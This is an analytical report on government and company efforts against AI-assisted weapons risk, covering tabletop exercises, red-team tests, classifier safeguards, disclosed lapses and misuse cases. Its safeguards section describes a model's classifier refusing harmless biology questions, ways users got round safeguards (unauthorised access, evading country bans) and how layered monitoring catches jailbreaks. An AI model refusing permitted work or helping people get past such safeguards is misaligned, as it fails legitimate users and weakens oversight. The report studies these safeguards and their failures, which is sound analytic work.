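In early 2026 the partnership ran into a dispute unrelated to the quality of the tests. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying the Department of Energy was reviewing all existing contracts and uses.

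The order need not have ended the tests, because testing a model for danger is different from relying on it. But a company that loses access to NNSA can't simply hire a replacement, as it could if it fell out with SecureBio. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should want to test it even, and perhaps especially, when it is angry with the developer.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing a different ability, hacking. These tests could still be relevant to nuclear safety, because the Frontier Model Forum emphasises computer security at nuclear sites. The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, has a key role. Its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI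 models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### What outsiders can conclude

Anthropic's published figures show that its classifier can sort clear examples, but they do not cover the model behind it. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether Claude gave NNSA's experts anything dangerous during a year of red-teaming. It may have built the classifier because of a worrying discovery, or as an easy precaution against something that had not happened yet.

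The absence of a public warning is also weak evidence that a model did well in testing, because NNSA might keep both good and bad results secret. A model's release is only slightly better evidence, because testing is voluntary and a developer might go ahead despite a bad result. The government does seem to take the risk seriously enough to spend a year of experts' time on it.

The results also become outdated, as those of uplift trials do. Even a full account of the 2024 pilot would provide little evidence of what a current model could do.

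NNSA could tell the public more without revealing how to make a nuclear weapon. It could name the models it tested and say when and for how long it tested them, whether the safeguards were on, and whether its staff measured uplift or only what information the models could provide. Publishing its conclusions is riskier, because they might direct people to a dangerous model, but members of Congress or outside scientists with clearances could review them in private.

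Radiological weapons would be a good place to start because they are the only type for which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift. Lackner and Kara left radioactive sources out of their report to keep its scope manageable, and Anthropic describes its classifier in terms of nuclear weapons. NNSA's remit includes radiological risk, so the agency may well have tested for it already.

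## What crisis exercises have found

Planners use tabletop exercises to study the decisions officials would face if someone used an AI model in an attack, which companies' testing may not prevent. RAND's Viral Uplift series, published in April 2026, and an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 both deal directly with AI and biological weapons.

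### How a tabletop exercise works

A RAND exercise takes two hours, and the players don't have to prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, though it covers a different crisis, a massive cyberattack by AI agents that have escaped human control. Ten to 16 people usually play the US president's senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume the world is otherwise much as it is today.

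In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to find out what the government could have done before the crisis.

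A notetaker records the discussion. After several runs with different players, RAND's analysts compare the notes and write an after-action report. They look for the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that players thought someone should have written. Some of the capabilities in the report are ones that players never asked for but the analysts inferred from the discussion.

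Many of the players are not officials. In the four runs of the cyberattack scenario, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one run had only one. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND wants a broad mix of players because the effects of advanced AI are uncertain. That is sensible for collecting ideas, but it makes the exercises a weaker guide to how a real cabinet would behave.

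Girven, a member of RAND's team, describes the goal of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025 the team had run 52 of them, based on nine scenarios.

### RAND's Viral Uplift series

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten Viral Uplift exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, people misuse AI models to create new biological threats. One AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

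The players therefore had to deal with an outbreak and an arms race at once, and a measure that helps with one may not help with the other. A vaccine against the escaped virus, for example, would not stop anyone from developing another virus.

The players' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological threats, which makes existing actors more effective, or a "game changer", which creates a new kind of threat. This question resembles the dispute over whether planners should count only attacks that AI makes possible for the first time.

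Players also had to choose between restricting AI models and pursuing particular actors. If AI mostly strengthens groups that intelligence agencies already watch, it makes sense to pursue those groups. If it makes thousands of new people dangerous, agencies can't watch them all, and restricting the models looks better. But the scenario also includes states, which may be able to build or steal their own models, so restricting American companies would address only part of the threat.

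Players also had to consider where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lie. Threatening to retaliate against anyone who uses such a weapon does not prevent accidents. To do that, a government would have to deter countries from developing the weapon at all, and so would need to decide how much evidence of a secret programme justifies sanctions or force. Finally, players had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, which is especially hard during a pandemic because the people working on a vaccine may need the same AI models.

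Participants ranked improved biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Shenk and colleagues also list proliferation monitoring and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

The ranking makes sense because early warning is useful whatever the answers to the other questions, and would help against an accident, an attack or a natural outbreak. Players in the cyberattack scenario looked for the same kind of "no-regret" measure when they could not tell who was attacking them. However, surveillance finds an outbreak only after it has started, so it reduces the damage but does little about the number of attempts or their chance of success. Monitoring proliferation would probably be more useful for the arms race in the second half of the scenario.

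### The Munich exercise

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 14 participants and two co-chairs. The group was more international than RAND's, with people from countries including China, Germany and the United States. It included company executives, public health experts and security experts.

The story had three parts, which the organisers called moves:

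- **July 2026:** An unusual outbreak has caused about 55,000 cases and 821 deaths in 13 countries. Investigators suspect that someone released the virus deliberately.
- **August 2026:** Nearly 10,000 people have died. The authorities have identified the attackers as a well-resourced extremist group with trained scientists, and have confirmed that it used specialised AI tools for biological design.
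- **August 2027:** There have been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. A vaccine has just become available.

In the last move, the participants played members of an international commission of inquiry who had to recommend how to prevent people from misusing such tools in future. Much of the exercise was therefore about policy after a disaster rather than managing one.

Participants found the scenario plausible, and none wanted to "wait and see". They agreed that the Biological Weapons Convention and bodies such as the World Health Organization lack the technical expertise and speed to handle AI-enabled threats. They did not want a new treaty system, preferring to improve existing arrangements and create an international forum where governments and experts could discuss risks and agree on danger signs.

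Participants disagreed about how much difference AI makes. Some pointed out that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and tacit knowledge. One argued that states need AI less because they already have experts, while others thought it could still make a state's weapons more effective. Another participant suggested that AI might help terrorists mostly with attack and states mostly with defence. That would be good news for countries with strong health systems, but nobody tested the idea.

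The group broadly agreed that the developers of biological AI tools should lead on safety standards. Several participants cited DNA synthesis companies, which set up voluntary screening of orders and customers, as an example to follow. Two of the 14 participants worked for one of those companies, Twist Bioscience. They know the subject well, but a different group might have paid more attention to companies that do not adopt voluntary measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts in its survey about mandatory screening.

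### Six ways to prevent misuse

The organisers gave participants six options and asked how effective and feasible each would be, and how much it would hold back useful science. One option, which the organisers call "managed access", was a form of trusted access with stricter checks on users of riskier tools.

| Option | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Trusted access to design tools | Most promising. Moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done well |
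| Incentives, such as making grants depend on biosecurity | Supported, especially within individual countries |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness, but only medium feasibility because the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but may not deter a determined attacker |
| Punishments and sanctions | Most divisive. International enforcement seemed unlikely |
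| Controls on training data | Least support. Most participants wanted to reject them or explore them only in narrow cases |

The participants' conclusion about training data is their least convincing. The organisers had proposed controls only on biological data that is not yet public or does not yet exist. Participants called controls infeasible because so much biological data is already public, and Severance and colleagues say there was little discussion of either kind of data in the proposal. The group seems to have rejected a broader proposal than the one it was given. Controls on new data might still be a bad idea, but the exercise is poor evidence against them.

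The support for trusted access is also less informative than it looks. Participants rated the options in general and did not replay the outbreak with any of them in place. The fictional attackers were well-funded, trained scientists, so the effectiveness of trusted access would depend heavily on how carefully someone checked each applicant. A rating of "moderately to highly effective" does not show how careful those checks would be.

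The final recommendations are the organisers' own and, according to Severance and colleagues, do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. The organisers recommend national AI safety institutes with biological expertise, a global platform for sharing good practice, research on safeguards, and greater use of AI in biodefence. Their example of such a platform is the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself set up. Participants did not compare the forum with other candidates, though it may well be the best one.

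### How the two exercises compare

| | RAND, Viral Uplift | NTI, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten runs, 119 participants | One run, 14 participants |
| Cause of the pandemic | Accidental release | Deliberate attack |
| Dangerous actors | Several states and other groups | One extremist group |
| Speed | Two turns in a two-hour meeting, with an arms race under way | Three moves covering 13 months |
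| Main question | What the US government needs in a crisis | How to prevent misuse of biological design tools |
| First choice | Surveillance and early warning | Trusted access |

The two groups made different first choices because RAND's players were looking for things a government would want during a crisis, while NTI's participants were looking for ways to prevent one. A government could reasonably want both early warning, which would reduce the damage from an attack, and trusted access, which would make an attack less likely to succeed. Neither exercise shows how to divide money between them.

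Both groups worried about holding back useful science. Neither scenario featured a lone novice, the kind of attacker that AI companies focused on in their early tests. Both scenarios are closer to Anthropic's scenario for novel weapons. The RAND scenario includes an accident, which makes it particularly useful because the companies' capability thresholds mostly concern people who mean to do harm.

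Exercises also differ in how they treat blame. In the 2025 Munich exercise, the authorities had identified the attackers by the second move, only four weeks after the first. An earlier NTI exercise, about an outbreak in the fictional country of Vestia, left more doubt about who was responsible. It exposed major gaps in how health and security officials share information and identify the culprit, and participants disagreed about how much effort to put into finding the perpetrators. Providing the culprit in Munich left more time for questions about AI, but it also removed one of the hardest parts of a real response.

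### Government and nuclear exercises

The UK has run a much bigger exercise, though its scenario involved neither AI nor an attacker. In a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), the government called Exercise Pegasus the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency planners. The exercise had three main days between 18 September and 30 October 2025, covering the emergence, containment and mitigation of a fictional outbreak.

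Exercise Pegasus is a poor guide to AI-assisted attacks, but it is a better test of whether institutions work because thousands of people from the relevant organisations took part. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* already draws on its early findings. The full report is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026).

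Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the hardest scenarios. Preliminary findings can justify immediate action if that action is mostly further analysis, but one day of discussion would be a weak basis for anything expensive.

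The nuclear exercises closest to this subject involve states that already have nuclear weapons, not AI helping someone to get one. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026), on the Guardian Tiger III exercise, concludes that the risk of a limited North Korean nuclear attack will probably grow over the next decade and that the United States and its allies are not preparing enough.

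League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI models as the players in a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. With AI players, organisers could run the same crisis hundreds of times without needing officials to take part. But League and Dawson say that the source of escalation by AI players is still unknown. Until researchers understand it, hundreds of runs would provide little evidence of how human leaders would act.

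### Gaps in authority and slow decisions

Exercises are a good way to find decisions that nobody is ready to make. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran RAND's format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). Each group of fifteen to twenty played a cabinet whose country had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks.

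The officials had not agreed on when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. International cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow.

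In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints, so any leverage the officials had over the first developer was now of little use.

The crisis was about cyberattacks, but a biological crisis would raise most of the same problems. Governments have not decided who can declare that a model has crossed a biological threshold, and they too depend on developers for much of the evidence. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline over Fable, which suggests that officials improvise in practice when they have no plan.

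The cyberattack scenario that Smith and colleagues describe also revealed incompatible options. Players who thought China was responsible regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent was acting on its own, players wanted to work closely with China to stop it from spreading. The US could hardly do both, so players put a high value on finding out quickly who was responsible. An official is more likely to remember this conclusion after having to choose than after reading it in a memo.

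Repeating an exercise with different groups helps to show whether a difficulty comes from the situation or from the participants. If ten groups get stuck at the same point, the situation is probably at least part of the cause. NTI's 2025 exercise had only one group, so its results don't allow this comparison.

### How the script shapes the findings

Exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers decide that it happens. Ten runs of Viral Uplift are all discussions of the same invented pandemic, so they provide no evidence of how often a real one would occur. Participants in Munich called their scenario plausible, but the organisers had written it to be plausible. For probabilities, planners have to use estimates like those from GovAI and the forecasters, even though those estimates have weaknesses.

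The death toll also comes from the script. In the epidemic model that Deloitte built for the Munich exercise, each infected person at first infects 2.4 others. After 30 days, measures such as masks and social distancing cut this by 40%, to 1.44, so the outbreak still grows. A 60% cut would have reduced it to 0.96, and the outbreak would have shrunk. The 40% figure draws on experience with Covid-19, but people might be much more careful with a disease that, like the fictional one, kills about 7% of those infected.

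The vaccine in the model arrives on day 400, too late to prevent most of the deaths. At the assumed four million doses a day, vaccinating the whole world would then take more than five years. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Its *New models of health-defence collaboration* describes a June 2026 exercise, held with RAND and Brown University, on how health and defence organisations could help. If the model had assumed faster vaccines or stricter precautions, the Munich participants would have faced a far smaller disaster and might have been less willing to restrict AI tools.

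The organisers' questions shape an exercise's findings as much as the plot does. RAND's analysts look for missing capabilities and unwritten plans, so they are almost certain to find some. Their format is poorly suited to showing that a government is already well prepared, or that one of its capabilities would be useless. In Munich, the organisers asked how to prevent misuse of biological design tools, so the participants proposed controls on those tools. If asked how to save the most lives for a billion dollars, they might have chosen ventilators or vaccine factories.

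Funding can affect which crises get an exercise. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, paid for the Munich exercise and is among the donors to RAND's AI series. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, but donors could still affect the choice of subject, since a foundation worried about engineered pandemics is unlikely to pay for an exercise about something more ordinary.

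In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that hypothetical threats like AI-enabled bioweapons already draw attention away from real ones, such as Russia's use of chloropicrin, a toxic chemical, in Ukraine. They also say that the US government has cut back its own expertise and closed forums where technical and policy staff met, which leaves more room for outsiders to speculate. They want officials to rely more on data about current weapons threats.

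The critics have a point about attention, because a fictional 60 million deaths is more memorable than a report on a chemical that armies are using today. Their objection is weaker against measures such as early warning, which would also help in ordinary emergencies, than against controls that are useful only if AI-assisted attacks are a serious risk. An exercise assumes that risk, so it cannot provide evidence for it.

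Organisers could learn more by changing one assumption at a time. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat their cyberattack scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, to see whether they help. Organisers could do the same with Viral Uplift by giving half the groups a working early-warning system. If those groups still could not agree on which actors to confront or when to escalate, better surveillance would not have solved their main problem.

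## Safeguards on models and what recorded misuse shows

Participants in the Munich exercise liked trusted access best of the six options. AI companies already use it alongside several other safeguards. Which safeguards matter most depends on the attacker a company is trying to stop.

### How the attacker determines the defence

Anthropic expects a novice to need guidance dozens of times, which would give the company many chances to notice. If its monitoring caught one dangerous conversation in ten and it banned anyone it caught, it would have a 96% chance of catching someone who needs 30 conversations, but a 27% chance of catching someone who needs three. The real chances are lower because some people look harmless in every conversation and others come back after a ban.

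A defence against novices can fail briefly and still work, as long as nobody gets sustained help. In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its developer meant to block, and a universal one works on most questions in a subject. The block can also be fairly narrow, because novices need help with known weapons and a classifier can cover that subject without blocking most of biology.

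Expert teams are harder to stop than novices. They already know the basics and may need only a few good answers, so a brief failure of the safeguards could be enough. They also ask the same questions as any research biologist, such as which hypothesis to test first or why an experiment gave an odd result. A company that wants to deny them this help has to refuse many ordinary professional questions about biology, and nearly everyone affected will be a legitimate user.

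### How the safeguards work

Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This costs nothing extra to run, but the model has only the current conversation to work from, and little information about who is asking. Developers also train it to be helpful, which can conflict with refusing.

Classifiers are a second check, and a company can retrain one in weeks without changing the main model. Anthropic's 2025 plan has two kinds. One works in real time and can stop an answer before the user sees it. The other is slower and more powerful, and checks conversations afterwards for signs of a jailbreak. Anthropic trains its biology classifiers from written rules about what to allow and block, which it calls a constitution.

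Trusted access lets legitimate researchers get some of the help that the classifiers would otherwise block. The company then has to judge a person or an institution instead of a conversation, which can be easier because a university, for example, has a public record to check.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses and report them privately. Government testers also look for weaknesses, and Mowshowitz says the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute comes close to finding everything a capable attacker could. A bounty that turns up nothing is therefore only modest evidence of safety. Anthropic's safeguards also include rapid response, which means fixing a weakness soon after someone finds it.

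Most of these measures work only while the company runs the model. Someone who stole the weights could run it without classifiers or monitoring, so companies have to protect the weights as well.

Several layers of safeguards can be much stronger than one. If a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests, a classifier catches 95%, and the two fail independently, only 1% of those requests get through. More get through if the requests that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier.

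### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first publicly available model in the company's most capable class. When a request triggered a classifier, the system passed the request to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at first and Opus 5 by August.

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the classifiers. This figure covers all users, so it is weak evidence of how often biologists trigger them. If 2% of sessions were about biology and Fable blocked all of them, 98% of sessions would still be unaffected.

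According to VKTR, Anthropic said it imposed the block because the model might give meaningful help to well-resourced malicious actors. Narrower classifiers on earlier models already covered novices, and the wide block was a defence against experts. It predictably blocked harmless requests too. One user complained that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and stopped some sessions partway through a task.

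The alternative, Anthropic says, was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. On that view biologists lost little, since they could still use the Opus models, and everyone else got Fable sooner. (A dispute over cybersecurity then interrupted access to Fable for part of June, as DIGIT reported.)

In August, Anthropic loosened the block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, Fable then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors and nurses got more help with clinical work. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it remained unusable for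 professional research and drug development.

At launch, the classifier also blocked a wide band of almost certainly harmless questions, so it could misjudge a dangerous request quite badly and still stop it. The new classifier blocks a narrower band, which leaves a smaller safety margin. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. A miss rate would have been more useful than the 85% reduction in blocks, because a classifier can also block less by missing dangerous requests.

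The change still looks sensible, because most of what Anthropic unblocked, such as explanations of blood test results, would be little help to the expert attackers it was worried about.

Vetted professionals now have another way to get access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. Biologists and chemists outside the programme would have to use the Opus models for the time being. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply for the newest Mythos model through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with more permissive safeguards for biology.

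### Eleven months without classifiers

Fable's block shows how much effort Anthropic puts into deciding what a classifier should allow. In August 2026, the company disclosed that its classifiers had not been running on one set of platforms.

The platforms were for contractors who talk to models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges there without the biological classifiers. The Next Web explains that a setting intended for internal use had mistakenly turned off both the blocking and the logging, so none of the traffic reached anyone who might have reviewed it.

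Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the novice attackers CB-1 covers.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use, but no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

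This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the result depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The red-teaming transcripts are also hard to judge, because asking dangerous questions was part of the job. If five of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

The lapse led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from its models. In February the company had called the risk very low, in a report that did not consider these platforms. It now rates the risk as low, both for February and for August. Anthropic made the change because the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", not because it had found an attacker. That reasoning is right, but because the ratings are given in words, readers can't tell how far the estimate moved.

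A second incident on the same platforms supports this point. A few contractors gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz thinks anyone exploiting the access was more likely to be copying the model's abilities than planning a biological attack.

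Companies spend a lot on testing whether a skilled person can get past a classifier, but this failure took no skill to exploit. They can check for such failures cheaply by regularly sending test prompts through every route into a model and raising an alarm if one that should be blocked gets an answer. Anthropic says it published the failure partly so that other developers would look for similar gaps. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival, so it is unclear whether Anthropic is less careful than other developers or more open about its failures.

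### The five cases of September 2026

Tests of models cannot show whether anyone would use them to develop a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) instead draws on people's actual conversations with Claude. The company believes no private firm had published anything like it before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved, and says the people are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm.

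| Case | Who the users appeared to be | What they wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers with civilian and military ties, sharing one platform | Help with a funding application for work that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit related research |
| 2 | A researcher with a credible institution | Weeks of help with planning and analysis, on a pathogen of pandemic concern | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
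| 3 | An applicant from a state-associated laboratory | A complete funding application for virus research | Did not block it |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Help designing substances that could become medicines or poisons | Mostly did not block it |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Similar work, and progress reports that kept some details vague | Mostly did not block it |

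None of the five cases involved Fable or a Mythos model. In case 2, Anthropic judged that Claude had given limited help, mostly clerical work on data, with some help on study design. In case 3, Opus 5 wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

Opus 5 is also the model that received the biology questions Fable blocked. Being sent to a weaker model is a much smaller obstacle if it can do that in an hour.

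Anthropic linked the users to institutions and state programmes, and found that they wanted US models enough to get round its ban on users in their countries. In case 1, it concluded from later documents that the research had gone beyond a proposal. In case 2, it concluded that the group probably had physical samples, though the plan was at a very early stage.

Anthropic could not tell what the work was for. Each project had a plausible peaceful purpose, and in case 3 the stated aim was to make a virus weaker. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In case 5, the user's request to keep descriptions vague is suspicious, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be discreet.

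Anthropic takes the cases as a sign that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and want Claude's help with it, not as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats". The evidence supports little more than that. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is misleading when it describes the company as having blocked "bad actors", because Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm and its classifiers let much of the work through.

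In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's biological policy work, writes that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. He is most encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity. In case 1, however, the platform's operator was using Claude again within days of the ban.

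### Why the cases strain a plan built around novices

None of these users was a novice, but novices may still be trying. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, which would not include a clumsy request that a classifier blocks at once. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which would not reveal lone amateurs, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

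Anthropic built the classifier on the models involved to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it worked roughly as intended in the first two cases. It was not designed to block cases 3 to 5, so it let them through. Extending it to cover them would block research aimed mostly at new medicines. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, and that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

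Trusted access would help, but checking credentials alone would not have excluded these people, because at least some were backed by real institutions. Anthropic would have had to reject them because of their institution or country, and doing that well requires knowing which laboratories are part of a weapons programme. Governments are much more likely than an AI company to know this.

Anthropic already relies on nationality to some extent. It banned the accounts in cases 4 and 5 for using Claude from countries where it does not offer service, not for the biology. It is unclear what rule the researchers would have broken if they had made the same requests from a country it serves. Excluding whole countries also shuts out the honest scientists behind most of those 35 efforts.

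The company wants to keep users' conversations long enough to investigate them, since a series of innocent-looking requests may be worrying only when someone reads them together. Businesses with trade secrets may not like this. It seems a reasonable condition for using the strongest biological capabilities, but less reasonable for someone who wants a blood test explained.

AI saved working scientists time, perhaps several weeks in the case of the funding application, rather than turning amateurs into experts as planners had expected. CB-1 does not cover this kind of help because the users are not novices. The reworded CB-2 does not really cover it either, because the scientists are still doing the work, only faster. A state programme could therefore get a lot of help from AI without any model reaching either threshold.

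### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI uses much the same layers as Anthropic. Its system for ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, and a slower model judges whether the content is dangerous. The slower model can be more discerning because it reads only a small share of the traffic. The model that answers the user can also refuse, which adds another layer. The weakness that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good reason to test these refusals separately.

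OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security before admitting them, and concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers. Selecting institutions makes sense if a good laboratory can supervise its own staff. It helps independent scientists and small companies less, and it would not settle the hard question from the September cases of how to treat a well-run laboratory that belongs to a hostile state.

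Google has said less in public about how its biological safeguards work. Its framework concentrates on the decision to release a model. Before general release of a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind is supposed to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. This requires the company to assess its safeguards as a whole, which is better than only checking that each layer is in place, but the company again judges its own argument.

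There are no comparable miss rates or false-alarm rates for the three companies, so nobody outside them can say whose safeguards are best, though an attacker could find out by trying all three. In case 1, the shared platform sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, so the researchers' access depended on the most permissive company, however strict Anthropic was.

### What openly released models change

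A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these safeguards. It cannot monitor conversations, ban users or require anyone to run a classifier. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but other people can undo this with further training.

Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay misuse. If a closed model becomes able to help novices in January and an open one catches up in October, perfect safeguards on the closed model would delay misuse by nine months. On GovAI's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year from lone attackers, that would save about 9,000 lives in expectation. The delay is well worth having, and governments can use it to build defences that do not depend on AI companies.

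Open models also limit how strict a closed model can usefully be. Anthropic learned about the five cases because the scientists used its servers. If it had blocked them completely, they might have moved to an open model on their own computers, and nobody would have known. A company gains little by refusing help that users can get just as well from an open model, and it can no longer monitor those who leave. Blocking is still the better choice for help that only the strongest closed models can provide.

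Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also narrow the gap between closed and open models. In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing this covertly with Claude. Mowshowitz points out that the copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Fable's biology block helps against distillation too, because other developers cannot train on answers that the model does not give.

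There are good arguments for open models. Scientists can use them when Fable refuses to help, independent researchers can study them closely, and access does not depend on one company's opinion of a laboratory or a country. Current open models may also add little danger from novices, if they help no more than the closed models did in Active Site's laboratory trial. However, that trial did not include expert teams.

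Uplift trials are slow, but this matters less for open models, which tend to trail closed ones. A trial of last year's best closed model may finish just before open models catch up to it. Developers should also test an open model with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them.

They have good reason to wait for the results. Anthropic loosened Fable's classifier two months after launch and could tighten it again at any time, but a developer cannot take back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

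## How planning shapes public defences and law

Safeguards on one AI model don't stop someone from using another model that lacks them, so governments also need defences that don't depend on those safeguards. They can watch for outbreaks, trace their origins, prepare vaccines and treatments, and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Surveillance, vaccines and tracing also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so a government can justify much of the cost even if it doubts that AI makes an attack more likely.

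### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Ordering DNA is one of the few points where a plan on a computer has to become something physical, and screening works the same way whether the plan came from a chatbot or a textbook.

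Screening works best against novices, who usually have no laboratory to vouch for them. It is much less effective against a state programme, or against scientists like those in Anthropic's September cases, who have plausible reasons for their orders. The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed still expected compulsory screening, together with well-protected models, to remove most of the extra risk from AI.

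American screening of nucleic acid synthesis began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes most steps since then as reactive. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, according to the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

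The replacement US policy on DNA screening came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

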